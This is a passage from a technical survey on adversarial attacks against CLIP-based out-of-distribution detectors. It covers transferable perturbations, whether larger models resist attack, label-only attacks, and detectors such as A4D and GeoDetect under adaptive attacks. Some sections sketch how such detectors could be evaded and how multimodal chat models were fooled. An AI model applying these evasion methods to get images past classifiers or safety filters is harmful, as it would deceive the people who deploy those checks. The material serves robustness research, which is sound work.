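The study has other limits. Its main ID→OOD results use a budget of 16/255, twice the common test budget on CIFAR-10 and sixteen times Fort's. It tested MCM and ordinary class probabilities, but not detectors that use negative labels.

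### Newer attacks that carry over to unseen models

Research since 2023 has made transferable attacks on CLIP stronger and easier to use. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a single perturbation that works on many images and many models, so the attacker can prepare it once and add it to every picture. They tested it with a budget of 12/255 on nine CLIP encoders that they had not used to compute it, including OpenAI's five and some much larger models.

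Success here means the share of its original accuracy that the attacked model lost. On average across the nine encoders and eight image collections, a pattern from one source model removed 48.4% of the accuracy, while patterns from pools of 16, 32 and 64 source models removed 69.2%, 73.6% and 75.6%. The first 16 models account for most of the gain, so an attacker does not need a huge pool. The same patterns also damaged image captioning and question answering in larger systems that contain a CLIP-type encoder, though usually less.

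That study uses the same objective as Away From Start, except that a single δ has to lower the average cosine over all the images. Such a pattern very likely affects MCM. But we can't infer from the lost accuracy how many images a detector would reject, because a pattern that pushes every photograph towards the same listed class could produce wrong labels with high scores.

Other attacks steer images towards content that the attacker chooses. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to produce perturbations that make an unrelated photograph resemble a target image to the model. It used a small CLIP and two other encoders, with a budget of 16/255. The paper tested whether two commercial models would match the attacked photograph to the target's description. GPT-4o mini rated it at least partly relevant in 38% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 31%. An older attack in the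 same test achieved 2% and 0%, so the higher rates did not come from the models accepting every description.

This experiment is closer to an OOD→ID attack on natural images than the noise experiment, because it started from ImageNet photographs. It was also harder in one respect, since the attacker had to imitate a particular image instead of a broad class. When CLIP ViT-L/14 had to find the matching caption among many, it ranked the right one first for only 12.0% of attacked images and in the top ten for 47.4%. Such partial success might be enough against a short class list, where the image only has to resemble "beagle" more than it resembles any of the 36 other breeds.

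Perturbations computed on the original CLIP work less well against fine-tuned versions. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DenseCLIP, a version adapted to locate objects. Perturbations computed on the original CLIP reduced DenseCLIP's object-detection performance by only 15.8% relative to its clean result, and perturbations computed on DenseCLIP reduced the original's success at matching images with captions by 9.0%. The paper's own method, MT-AdvCLIP, attacks the two models in turn and splits a budget of 8/255 between them. It achieved reductions of 78.8% and 99.5%, respectively.

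Those last figures show that one perturbation can fool both models, but the attacker had the weights of both, so the figures are not evidence that an attack on the public CLIP will fool an unknown adaptation. The low figures for the single-model attacks are better evidence on that point, and they agree with what Pulfer and colleagues found for full fine-tuning.

Attacks also transfer less well to models trained to resist them. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports that its method, the best in the comparison, had an average success rate of 17.04% on such models at 16/255.

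The experiments on X-Transfer, AnyAttack and MT-AdvCLIP measured classification, retrieval, captioning, question answering, object detection or segmentation, but not OOD scores. The main black-box figures for CLIP-based rejection therefore still come from the 2023 study.

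## Do larger models and broader pretraining make the scores harder to attack?

Larger CLIP models detect natural out-of-distribution images better than smaller ones, but there is no good evidence that their scores are harder to attack. A CLIP image encoder with 1.8 billion parameters lost its ability to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images under attack. The few experiments on models of several sizes use attack budgets at which every model fails, so they can't show whether larger models are harder to attack at smaller budgets.

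### What size and data do for natural images

Models that classify images more accurately also tend to be better at detecting out-of-distribution images. In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues tested 25 pretrained image encoders on four tasks. Two tasks paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, with each serving once as the in-distribution dataset. The other two used ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset and took out-of-distribution images from ImageNet-O and NINCO, which contain photographs of classes outside ImageNet. Among the CLIP models, classification accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the variation in AUROC on every task.

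Both measurements compared images with other images and did not use the class names. Each encoder classified a test image by a vote among the 20 most similar training images, and the test image's OOD score was its similarity to the closest one. The correlation is therefore about the quality of the image embeddings and does not test MCM directly.

Adaloglou and colleagues also ran an MCM-style score on four CLIP models, with ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the list:

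| Image encoder | Parameters | iNaturalist AUROC | ImageNet-O AUROC | NINCO AUROC | NINCO FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 89.6% | 79.5% | 72.4% | 83.1% |
| ViT-L | 303 million | 91.0% | 81.5% | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| ViT-H | 631 million | 90.5% | 87.0% | 83.0% | 74.2% |
| ViT-G | 1,843 million | 90.6% | 88.1% | 83.4% | 71.3% |

The gains are almost all on the harder collections. AUROC on NINCO rose by 11 points from the smallest model to the largest but barely changed on the iNaturalist plants. The gains also shrink as the models get larger. ViT-G has nearly three times as many parameters as ViT-H but scores only 0.4 points higher on NINCO, and it still accepts 71% of the NINCO photographs. The table does not isolate the effect of size, because the two smaller models were trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs and the two larger ones on LAION's two billion.

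Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) examined the training data in more detail in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*. They ran MCM on 51 zero-shot CLIP models, using ImageNet classes as in-distribution and five other datasets as out-of-distribution, and compared them with 32 fine-tuned CLIP models and 127 standard ImageNet models. The zero-shot models were trained on either OpenAI's image-text pairs or subsets of LAION containing 80 million to two billion pairs.

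Accuracy predicted out-of-distribution detection well among zero-shot models trained on data from the same source, but the relationship differed between the two sources. At equal accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data detected out-of-distribution images better on three of the five collections. Tu and colleagues concluded that the source of the data matters more than the amount. They found no clear link between accuracy and detection among CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet.

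Their extended study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), covers 84 zero-shot models and compares datasets for the same encoder. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, averaged over six foreign collections:

| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 84%, 65% | 86%, 59% |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 85%, 64% | 88%, 52% |
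| MetaCLIP, 400 million filtered pairs | 85%, 62% | 89%, 50% |
| DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 88%, 52% | 91%, 39% |

Training on five times as much LAION data raised AUROC by one or two points. Switching from LAION to the filtered DFN collection of the same size raised it by three points for both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Moving from the smaller encoder to the larger one raised it by the same amount when both were trained on LAION's two billion pairs. Training on MetaCLIP's 400 million filtered pairs gave slightly lower error rates than training on LAION's two billion.

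The link between accuracy and detection also weakens when the training method changes. SigLIP, a CLIP-like model from Google trained with a different loss, reached an AUROC of 91% with its large encoder. ViTamin, another CLIP-like model, classified more accurately than SigLIP (79% against 75%) but had a lower AUROC of 89%.

### Why better detection need not mean a harder attack

A benchmark of natural images shows on which side of the threshold an image falls. An attacker also needs to know how quickly the score changes. Suppose a foreign image scores m below the threshold, and g is the gradient of its score with respect to the pixel values. By the linear argument used earlier, a budget of ε can raise the score by up to ε Σ|gᵢ|, so the smallest budget that gets the image accepted is roughly

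ε* = m / Σ|gᵢ|.

In the pet app, the train photograph's score has to rise by 0.006. Suppose a larger model puts the train twice as far below the threshold, at a distance of 0.012. If its score is also twice as sensitive to the pixels, the attacker needs the same budget. Better detection on natural images is evidence about the distance m but not about the sensitivity, so we can't infer ε* from AUROC on clean images and have to run an attack to measure it.

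### An attack on a 1.8-billion-parameter encoder

Adaloglou and colleagues attacked CLIP ViT-G, the largest model in the table above, with CIFAR-100 as the list and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as the foreign ones. For each foreign image x′ they picked a random CIFAR-100 training image x and looked for a perturbation ρ that achieves

max cos(g(x′ + ρ), g(x)),

where g now stands for the image encoder. In one example, a photograph of a deer takes on nearly the same embedding as a photograph of an apple. The attacker needs the model and one picture of something on the list, but no class names and no knowledge of the detector's formula.

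The perturbation starts as faint random noise, and the Adam optimiser adjusts it over 250 steps. In the test, the researchers removed the target image x from the reference images so that the nearest-neighbour detector could not match the attacked image with it.

| OOD score | Clean AUROC | Attacked | Attacked, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the nearest listed image | 87.6% | 50.3% | 55.8% |
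| MCM-style score | 94.2% | 49.5% | 51.9% |

(The paper's introduction gives 86.2% as the starting value for the nearest-neighbour score, while its results give 87.6%. The difference has no bearing on the conclusion.)

The smoothed version adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, because the plain perturbations were quite visible along the edges of the square patches into which a Vision Transformer divides an image. That visibility is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that people cannot see the changes, at least for the unsmoothed images. The penalty weakened the attack only slightly, and least against the MCM-style score.

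The attack never used the text encoder, yet it lowered AUROC more for the MCM-style score, which relies on class names (44.7 points), than for the nearest-neighbour score (37.3 points). It can work without the text encoder because images with the same embedding get the same score. A perfect copy of an embedding would therefore also defeat NegLabel and the relative Mahalanobis distance.

Adaloglou and colleagues limited the number of steps but not the total size of the change, so their experiment does not show how small a perturbation is enough. With their step size of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel value that moved in the same direction at every step could shift by roughly 64 levels, although most values probably moved much less. They attacked only ViT-G, so the experiment also does not show whether a smaller CLIP model would have failed sooner.

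### Why 50% is a complete success for this attack

When an attack that copies embeddings succeeds completely, it gives an AUROC of 50%, although other attacks have driven AUROC close to zero. If every attacked image has the embedding of a random listed image, their scores follow the same distribution as the listed images' scores. In a random pair of one attacked and one listed image, either is then equally likely to score higher, so the AUROC is 50% whatever formula the detector uses.

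A threshold that accepts 95% of listed images also accepts 95% of perfect copies, so FPR95 would be 95%. An attacker who maximises the score instead can make foreign images look more typical of the list than its real members. Inkawhich and colleagues did this with their noise images, which had an AUROC of at most 0.2% and an FPR95 of 100% on the model whose weights they used. The two outcomes differ by about 50 points in AUROC but by only five points in the share of attacked images accepted.

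ViT-G's 50% and the result of less than 10% that Fort obtained on a smaller CLIP therefore don't show that the larger model resists attack better, because the attacks had different goals. Fort's attack pushed the score as high as it would go, while the attack on ViT-G aimed to match an ordinary listed image and succeeded.

An AUROC near 50% does not prove that every copy was perfect, because some images could have overshot while others fell short. If half the attacked images scored above every listed image and half scored below all of them, AUROC would be 50%, but FPR95 would be only 50%. Reporting FPR95 for the attacked images would settle the matter, but Adaloglou and colleagues don't report it.

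### White-box results by model size

Only Inkawhich and colleagues compare attacked CLIP detectors across several sizes. Their ID→OOD attack turns an in-distribution image's embedding away from its original direction. The table gives the share of attacked images that each model rejected when the attacker used that model's weights, so a higher number means a more successful attack.

| Model attacked | Pets | Food-101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
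|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 85.0% | 76.9% | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 76.8% | 90.6% | 95.8% | 50.4% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 93.5% | 87.8% | 97.2% | 62.7% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 69.3% | 84.1% | 96.8% | 74.4% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 96.5% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 80.6% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 85.3% |

Larger models appear easier to attack, but there are several reasons not to trust this trend. On all four lists, the share of attacked images rejected rises with size among the LAION models and is higher for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 than for its ViT-B/32.

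The budget of 16/255 overwhelmed every model. Classification accuracy on the attacked images fell to 3.6% or less for all the LAION models, on every list. If the small model failed at 2/255 and the large one at 6/255, both would also fail at 16/255, hiding the threefold difference in robustness. The researchers also tested smaller budgets, but ViT-H/14 was the only target whose weights the attacker had, so those results can't be compared across sizes either.

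Once an attack has moved every embedding far from its starting point, the rejection rate depends mostly on where the embeddings end up. LAION's ViT-B/32 gave the wrong breed to nearly all the attacked pet photographs it accepted, so its low rejection rate does not mean it withstood the attack. Ranking the models by accuracy reverses the order on some lists. On ImageNet-20, LAION's ViT-B/32 classified 0.5% of attacked images correctly, compared with 3.6% for ViT-L/14 and 2.7% for ViT-H/14, though all three figures are negligible.

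Each model also has its own threshold, set so that 95% of its clean listed images pass. Suppose two models both give an attacked beagle image an MCM score of 0.258. A model whose clean scores are spread out might have a threshold of 0.255 and pass the image, while one whose clean scores are tightly packed might have a threshold of 0.262 and reject it. Only one model then counts as fooled, even though the attack left both with the same score.

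This attack produces embeddings that resemble nothing on the list, and a good detector should reject images with such embeddings. With the ImageNet-100 list, LAION's ViT-B/32 rejected an average of 57% of natural images of unlisted classes across four collections, and ViT-L/14 rejected 70%. The share of attacked listed images that the models rejected rose by less, from 74.4% to 80.6%. The larger model may simply be better at detecting unfamiliar embeddings, including those produced by an attack.

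The models also differ in ways other than size. OpenAI trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 on the same data, and they have almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/16 divides the image into smaller patches. That change alone lowered the rejection rate on pets by 8.2 points and raised it on Food-101 by 13.7. Many of the differences between model sizes in the table are no larger than these.

#### The effect of the training data

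The same table allows a rough test of broader pretraining, because OpenAI and LAION both trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. OpenAI trained its versions on 400 million image-text pairs, while LAION probably used its collection of two billion.

Across both encoders and all four lists, the LAION model rejected more attacked images than OpenAI's in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was ViT-B/32 on pets, where OpenAI's model rejected 85.0% and LAION's rejected 69.3%. With the same encoder on ImageNet-100, LAION's model rejected 74.4% and OpenAI's rejected 51.0%.

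A stricter threshold cannot explain the whole gap, because with the ImageNet-100 list, LAION's ViT-B/32 rejected fewer natural foreign images than OpenAI's (57% against 65% on average) but far more attacked ones. There is no sign that the larger dataset protected the score from this attack, and some sign that it made the score easier to attack. The cause is unknown, since the source of the image-text pairs, the filtering and the training recipe changed along with the amount of data.

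#### Attacks computed on another model

Perturbations made on another model show no consistent effect of target size either. Inkawhich and colleagues tested the same pet images on all three OpenAI models. With perturbations from LAION's large ViT-H/14, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 rejected 79.4%, 93.0% and 96.0% of the images, so the largest target did worst. It did best when the perturbations came from LAION's small ViT-B/32, which led the three models to reject 93.6%, 94.8% and 83.1%. As in the earlier transfer results, the target's resemblance to the source seems to matter more than its size.

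### Evidence from newer and larger systems

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) has the best-controlled comparison of model sizes. It attacked versions of DINOv2, Meta's image encoder trained without captions, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. The relevant test used the same objective as Inkawhich and colleagues, with 50 steps and a budget of only 3/255.

The task was to retrieve matching photographs from a collection by comparing embeddings, much as a nearest-neighbour OOD score does. On clean images, retrieval precision rose with model size, from 84.5% to 88.2% and 88.9%. Under PGD it fell to 0.46% for all three models, and under two attacks designed to transfer better it stayed below 1.6%. The extra parameters therefore gave no useful protection against attacks of three levels. But precision again fell almost to zero for every model, so the large model could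 still be slightly more robust to attacks of one level or less.

Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attacked a DINOv2 detector in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. The detector looks for defects in photographs of manufactured objects by comparing parts of each image with a few normal examples. At 8/255, the attack made the detector rank normal objects as more defective than damaged ones.

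#### Robustness that improves with scale

Scale helps against image changes that are not computed from the model's gradient. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, including SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. They counted how often a model that had classified an image correctly got it wrong after a change in colour, an overlaid geometric pattern, an added object, ordinary image corruption or a shift to an artistic style.

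On average, the error rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images. Larger models are usually trained on more data, so the researchers also estimated both effects together. The effect of model size was still 12.5 points, while the effect of data fell to 0.5 points. The largest DINOv2 had the lowest error rate, 10.3%, and the larger SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models came close.

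The paper calls these changes "black-box attacks", but the attacker doesn't search for the change that harms a particular model most. They belong with the noise and blur tests discussed earlier, under which CLIP-based detectors also held up fairly well. Zimmerli and colleagues leave to future work whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks. Even under ordinary disturbances, size may not affect all models the same way, since *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports different effects for CLIP and DINOv2.

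#### SigLIP and DINOv3

*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compares six encoders under computed attacks that steer an image towards a chosen target. At every attack budget, SigLIP's results resembled those of ordinary CLIP and differed clearly from those of four encoders trained for robustness. SigLIP differs from the CLIP models in its loss, scale and training recipe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these, but it suggests that together they gave little of the protection that robust training gives.

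DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, would be well suited to testing whether larger models make the scores harder to attack, because its models range from 21 million to 6.7 billion parameters (*DINOv3*, 2025). No published study appears to compare attacks across model sizes in either DINOv3 or SigLIP 2.

*Vision Transformers* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns instead of faint changes to every pixel. Patches computed on convolutional networks fooled an ordinary Vision Transformer 66.4% of the time when it was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 40.0% of the time when it was trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which fits the idea that broader pretraining helps. But the patches fooled the one DINOv3 model tested, a ViT-B, 65.2% of the time, even though it had learned from far more images than either ordinary model.

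#### Chat models that can see

A multimodal chat model adds a large language model to an image encoder. The available tests give little evidence that the language model detects when the encoder's output makes no sense. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, which combines a CLIP encoder with a seven-billion-parameter language model. Attacks with a budget of 4/255 cut its captioning score on the COCO photographs from 121.3 to 12.9, and its score on questions that require outside knowledge from 56.3% to 11.7%.

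Belousov and colleagues attacked PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter Google model with a SigLIP encoder, at 3/255. Their attacks were untargeted and disturbed only the encoder's output. The strongest attack reduced accuracy from 95.9% to 71.0% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives about 50%, and from 77.1% to 32.7% on open questions. PaliGemma kept more of its performance than LLaVA, but the attack was weaker and the tasks differed, so the results do not show which model is more robust.

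These experiments measured captions and answers. No one appears to have published an attack on a chat model asked whether an object belongs to a given list. Such a model could reject an image in words instead of comparing a score with a threshold, so the attacker would have a different target. But the model would still depend on an encoder that small perturbations can mislead.

#### When a defence is in place

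Model size may matter more once a developer adds a defence. Belousov and colleagues reduced each colour channel to three levels before the image reached the encoder. With this defence, retrieval precision under their strongest attack was 72.0% for the smallest model, 82.8% for the middle one and 88.9% for the largest.

The larger models also coped better with the coarse colours on clean images, where the largest lost 0.3 points of precision and the smallest lost 7.3. Some of their advantage under attack therefore comes from tolerating this defence, and is not evidence that the larger encoders are harder to attack.

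## If an attack aims only at the class label, does the detector notice?

The detector sometimes notices an attack aimed only at the class label, depending on when the attack stops. An attack that stops as soon as the model predicts a wrong class tends to leave the image with a low score, so the detector often rejects it. An attack that continues until the model assigns the wrong class a high probability can leave the image with a score as high as a clean image's, or higher. Detectors built to catch attacked images usually do much better than the ordinary scores, but they lose most of that advantage once the attacker knows about them.

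### Where a label attack leaves the image

In the pet app, the clean beagle photograph had a similarity of 0.30 to "beagle" and 0.20 to each of the other three breeds, which gave it an MCM score of 0.269 at τ = 1, above the threshold of 0.26. Suppose one of the other breeds is the Persian cat. An attack that stops just after the label changes might leave a similarity of 0.251 to the cat and 0.249 to the beagle, with the other two still at 0.20. The score is then 0.257, below the threshold, so the app rejects the photograph. If the attack continues until the cat has 0.30 and the beagle 0.20, the score returns to 0.269 and the app reports a Persian cat.

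Attacks without a destination class, such as Away From Start, also tend to end at low scores.

PGD usually goes past the point where the label changes, because its loss, −log p_y for the correct class y, keeps growing. Apart from a scale factor, the gradient is the one derived earlier for MCM, with the sign reversed and the correct class in place of the best match:

∇J = (1/τ)(Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ − t_y).

Once "Persian cat" has most of the probability, the sum is close to its sentence embedding, so every further step moves the image towards "Persian cat" and away from "beagle". If the attack still has budget left at that point, it often produces a high score, even though the attacker didn't aim for one.

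Results on ordinary classifiers fit this account. Lorenz and colleagues compared PGD with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of MSP, meaning the chance that a clean image scores higher than an attacked one, was 86.85% against DeepFool and 43.62% against PGD. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the figures were 60.76% and 4.08%, so the classifier was more confident on the PGD image than on the clean one in about 96% of pairs.

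In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP was often less uncertain about attacked CIFAR-10 images than about clean ones, even though the attacks changed no pixel value by more than one level. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and CW, the Carlini-Wagner attack. They saw the same trend on other datasets. Their uncertainty measure differs from MCM. It treats each similarity as evidence for a class, and it falls when the total evidence grows or when one class has most of it. Even so, the result shows that we can't assume attacked images will look uncertain to the model.

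### How well plain confidence separates attacked images

Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured this on CLIP-style models in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. They attacked three encoders (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and a ConvNeXt) on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have ten classes each, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. The attacker had the model's weights and the class names, and aimed only at the label. The attack could change each pixel value by up to about 10 levels, or 8 on STL-10.

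Besides PGD, CW and AutoAttack, they used MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the gradient steps, and Flow, which bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. The table gives MSP's AUROC for separating clean from attacked images with ViT-B/16.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.95% | 67.43% | 99.42% |
| MI-FGSM | 92.59% | 69.69% | 99.88% |
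| CW | 70.39% | 62.62% | 99.98% |
| Flow | 94.04% | 74.82% | 99.45% |
| AutoAttack | 94.37% | 88.20% | 99.96% |

With all three encoders, CW is the hardest attack to detect on the two short lists and the easiest on the long one. CW has a setting, κ, for how far the wrong class should lead. Carlini and Wagner (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that κ = 0 gives an image that the model only just misclassifies, and a larger κ gives a more confident mistake. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set κ to 10. CLIP normally multiplies similarities by 100, so the target lead is 0.10 in similarity, the same as the clean beagle's.

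That may explain the reversal. With ten classes, clean images probably have confident labels too, so a confident mistake looks normal. With 200 classes, the probability for a clean image is spread over more classes and its top label is less confident, so attacked images could stand out by being too confident.

The 99.98% AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet could be bad news for an OOD detector. It means that MSP separates the attacked images from the others almost perfectly, but the paper does not report which group scores higher. An OOD detector rejects only low scores, so if the attacked images score higher, it would accept nearly all of them, and its AUROC on the same scores would be close to zero. (The same reversal would turn the 4.08% that Lorenz and colleagues measured into 95.92%.) A developer could catch such images by also flagging suspiciously high scores, but none of the standard CLIP detectors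 does that.

### Responses to 70 general prompts

The detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose does not use the class list. It compares each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants, and looks for unusual patterns in the 70 similarities. A label attack is designed to change the image's similarities to the class sentences, and the hope is that it also disturbs the 70 similarities in ways not seen in natural images.

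The detector condenses the pattern into 43 numbers. Twenty-eight of them describe the seven categories, with four statistics each, such as the average and the strongest response. Others measure whether prompts with similar meanings get similar responses. For this, the detector links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and computes

E = ½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)²,

where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between prompts i and j. E is large when closely related prompts disagree about the image. Two more numbers give the Mahalanobis distance between the responses and those of clean images, for the two strongest categories.

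The detector also very slightly shifts, blurs or changes the contrast of the image and measures how much the responses change. Some test-time defences use a related clue, the unusual stability of attacked images under noise. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, uses the 43 numbers to decide whether the image was attacked, while CLIP stays unchanged.

Each cell in the next table gives two AUROCs for ViT-B/16. The first is for a network trained on the same attack it was tested on, and the second is for a network trained only on PGD.

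| Attack | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.87% | 98.02% | 98.15% |
| MI-FGSM | 98.58%, 95.07% | 96.98%, 94.06% | 99.77%, 99.50% |
| CW | 99.59%, 90.35% | 98.23%, 93.40% | 99.52%, 98.71% |
| Flow | 99.91%, 96.60% | 99.48%, 92.30% | 99.68%, 96.56% |
| AutoAttack | 99.01%, 97.84% | 99.44%, 98.52% | 99.87%, 99.81% |

The gain over MSP is largest, at 36 points, for CW on STL-10, where MSP was weakest. Most of the gain remains when the network was not trained on the attack. But on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/16, plain MSP beat the trained detector on every attack except Flow, by about a point or less. Its lead was larger with ViT-B/32, where it scored 99.50% against 91.68% on CW and 96.99% against 91.04% on AutoAttack.

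The category statistics alone gave 94.69% against PGD on CIFAR-10, and adding the stability measurements raised this to 97.78%, the largest improvement from any addition. The stability measurements also require the most computation. The full detector runs the encoder four times per image and takes about 29 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 6 milliseconds for MSP.

A detector with a very high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the full detector caught 92.85% of the PGD images. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, about 98% of the detector's alarms would be false.

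None of these attacks took the detector into account. In a separate test on ViT-B/16, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also optimised the attacks against the detector. Its AUROC averaged 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10 over PGD, CW and Flow, about 20 and 15 points below the averages for the same three attacks in the table. The detector still did better than four others based on distances between embeddings, which averaged 65% to 75% when the attacks targeted each of them. But the paper gives little detail on how the attacks took the detector into account, and a stronger attack could lower these figures.

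### Ten captions about noise

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2026, Krakover, Levi and colleagues use CLIP to inspect images meant for another classifier. Their detector, A4D, measures each image's similarity to ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with adversarial perturbations". They first compute these similarities for 200 clean images and take the first principal component, the weighted combination of the ten similarities that varies most among clean images. A new image's score is its value on that combination.

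Krakover and colleagues computed seven kinds of attack on four ordinary classifiers, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that take one. On Tiny-ImageNet, AUROC averaged between 92.47% and 93.32% for three of the classifiers and 84.97% for the fourth, ConvNeXt-Tiny. CW and DeepFool were much harder to detect, with AUROCs from 62.83% to 86.27%. They found that the perturbations from these two attacks follow the edges in the picture, while those from the other attacks look more like noise.

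A4D appears to detect mostly noise. A simple wavelet estimate of image noise, which doesn't use CLIP, did better than A4D against FGSM on the ResNet34 classifier (99.58% against 94.70%), although it was useless against CW. A4D is also sensitive to the wording of its captions. "A noisy image" did not separate clean from attacked images at all, and Krakover and colleagues picked their captions by hand based on validation results. The design of the method therefore drew on attacked images, although it doesn't need them once it is running.

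Krakover and colleagues report no adaptive attack, and the formula gives little reason to expect that A4D would withstand one. With the image embedding z and the caption embeddings tⱼ scaled to length one, the score is

S = Σⱼ vⱼ(z · tⱼ − mⱼ)/σⱼ = z · w − c,

where mⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of clean images' similarity to caption j, and vⱼ is its weight. The ten captions collapse into a single direction, w = Σⱼ vⱼtⱼ/σⱼ, and a constant c. An attacker who has CLIP and the captions can estimate w from any similar set of clean images, then add one term to the attack that keeps the embedding from moving along it. For an app that uses CLIP as its classifier, the attacker is already computing gradients through the same encoder.

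### Distances between embeddings

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also presented at ECCV, uses no text for its score. It builds on the observation that CLIP's embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Attacks tend to push embeddings in directions in which clean embeddings vary little, so an attacked embedding should lie further from clean embeddings than another clean one would.

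They tried four measures of this. The simplest, k-NN, is the average distance to the ten nearest embeddings in a random batch of 128 clean images. Another, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows as one moves outward from the image:

LID = −[(1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ/r_max)]⁻¹,

where r₁ to r_k are the distances to the nearest k clean images and r_max is the largest of them. A logistic regression combines the LID values from several layers of the encoder. The other two measures are the Mahalanobis distance and an estimate of the density of clean embeddings around the image.

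Against 8/255 attacks on the embedding of CLIP ResNet-50, k-NN scored between 99.65% and 100% on five image datasets. MCM, the comparison method, ranged from 41.13% on CIFAR-100 to 95.82% on STL-10. MCM can therefore detect untargeted attacks easily on some datasets but cannot detect them on others.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also prove that attacked embeddings lie further away on average, assuming that clean embeddings stay within a distance α of a smooth surface and attacked ones lie more than 3α from it. This assumption fits an attacker who simply wants to move the embedding as far as possible, but it does not cover one who imitates the embedding of an ordinary image, as in the earlier attack on ViT-G.

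Adaptive attacks were also tested, on the task of matching photographs with captions. The attacker maximises the attack objective minus 0.1 times the detector's score. The attacker knows the detection method but uses a different batch of clean images from the detector's. The table gives AUROC for attacks on the image alone.

| CLIP version and data | k-NN, unaware | k-NN, aware | LID, unaware | LID, aware |
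|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Flickr30k | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 99.97% | 74.47% | 99.54% | 93.14% |
| ViT-B/16, Flickr30k | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| ViT-B/16, COCO | 100% | 68.44% | 99.98% | 83.82% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call the detector robust under these attacks. That fairly describes LID on COCO, but it is hard to accept for k-NN, which lost at least 25 points everywhere, or for LID where it scored 31.56% and the attacked images looked more normal than clean ones. The weight was also fixed at 0.1, but an attacker could try others.

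GeoDetect may also be weak against attacks that change the image as little as possible, which the main experiments do not include. On ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Lorenz and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance detected PGD almost perfectly (AUROC 99.95%) but did no better than chance against DeepFool (49.18%), which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. MSP did better against DeepFool than against PGD. Combining a distance with a confidence score might therefore catch more attackers who are unaware of the detector than either one alone.

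### Should an OOD detector have to withstand attacks?

Lorenz and colleagues want every OOD benchmark to include attacked images. Standard collections such as OpenOOD test only natural changes, which they argue makes detectors seem more ready for the open world than they are. They tested 16 detectors that don't require retraining the classifier, and all performed inadequately overall.

Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing. A detector should first face strong attacks, which excludes FGSM, and then more realistic data and models than small CIFAR classifiers. At the third level, its designers develop a countermeasure, and at the fourth they test it against adaptive attacks, including ones that make out-of-distribution images pass as in-distribution. Lorenz and colleagues ask everyone to complete at least the first level. They include the fourth for completeness and do not see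 it as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors.

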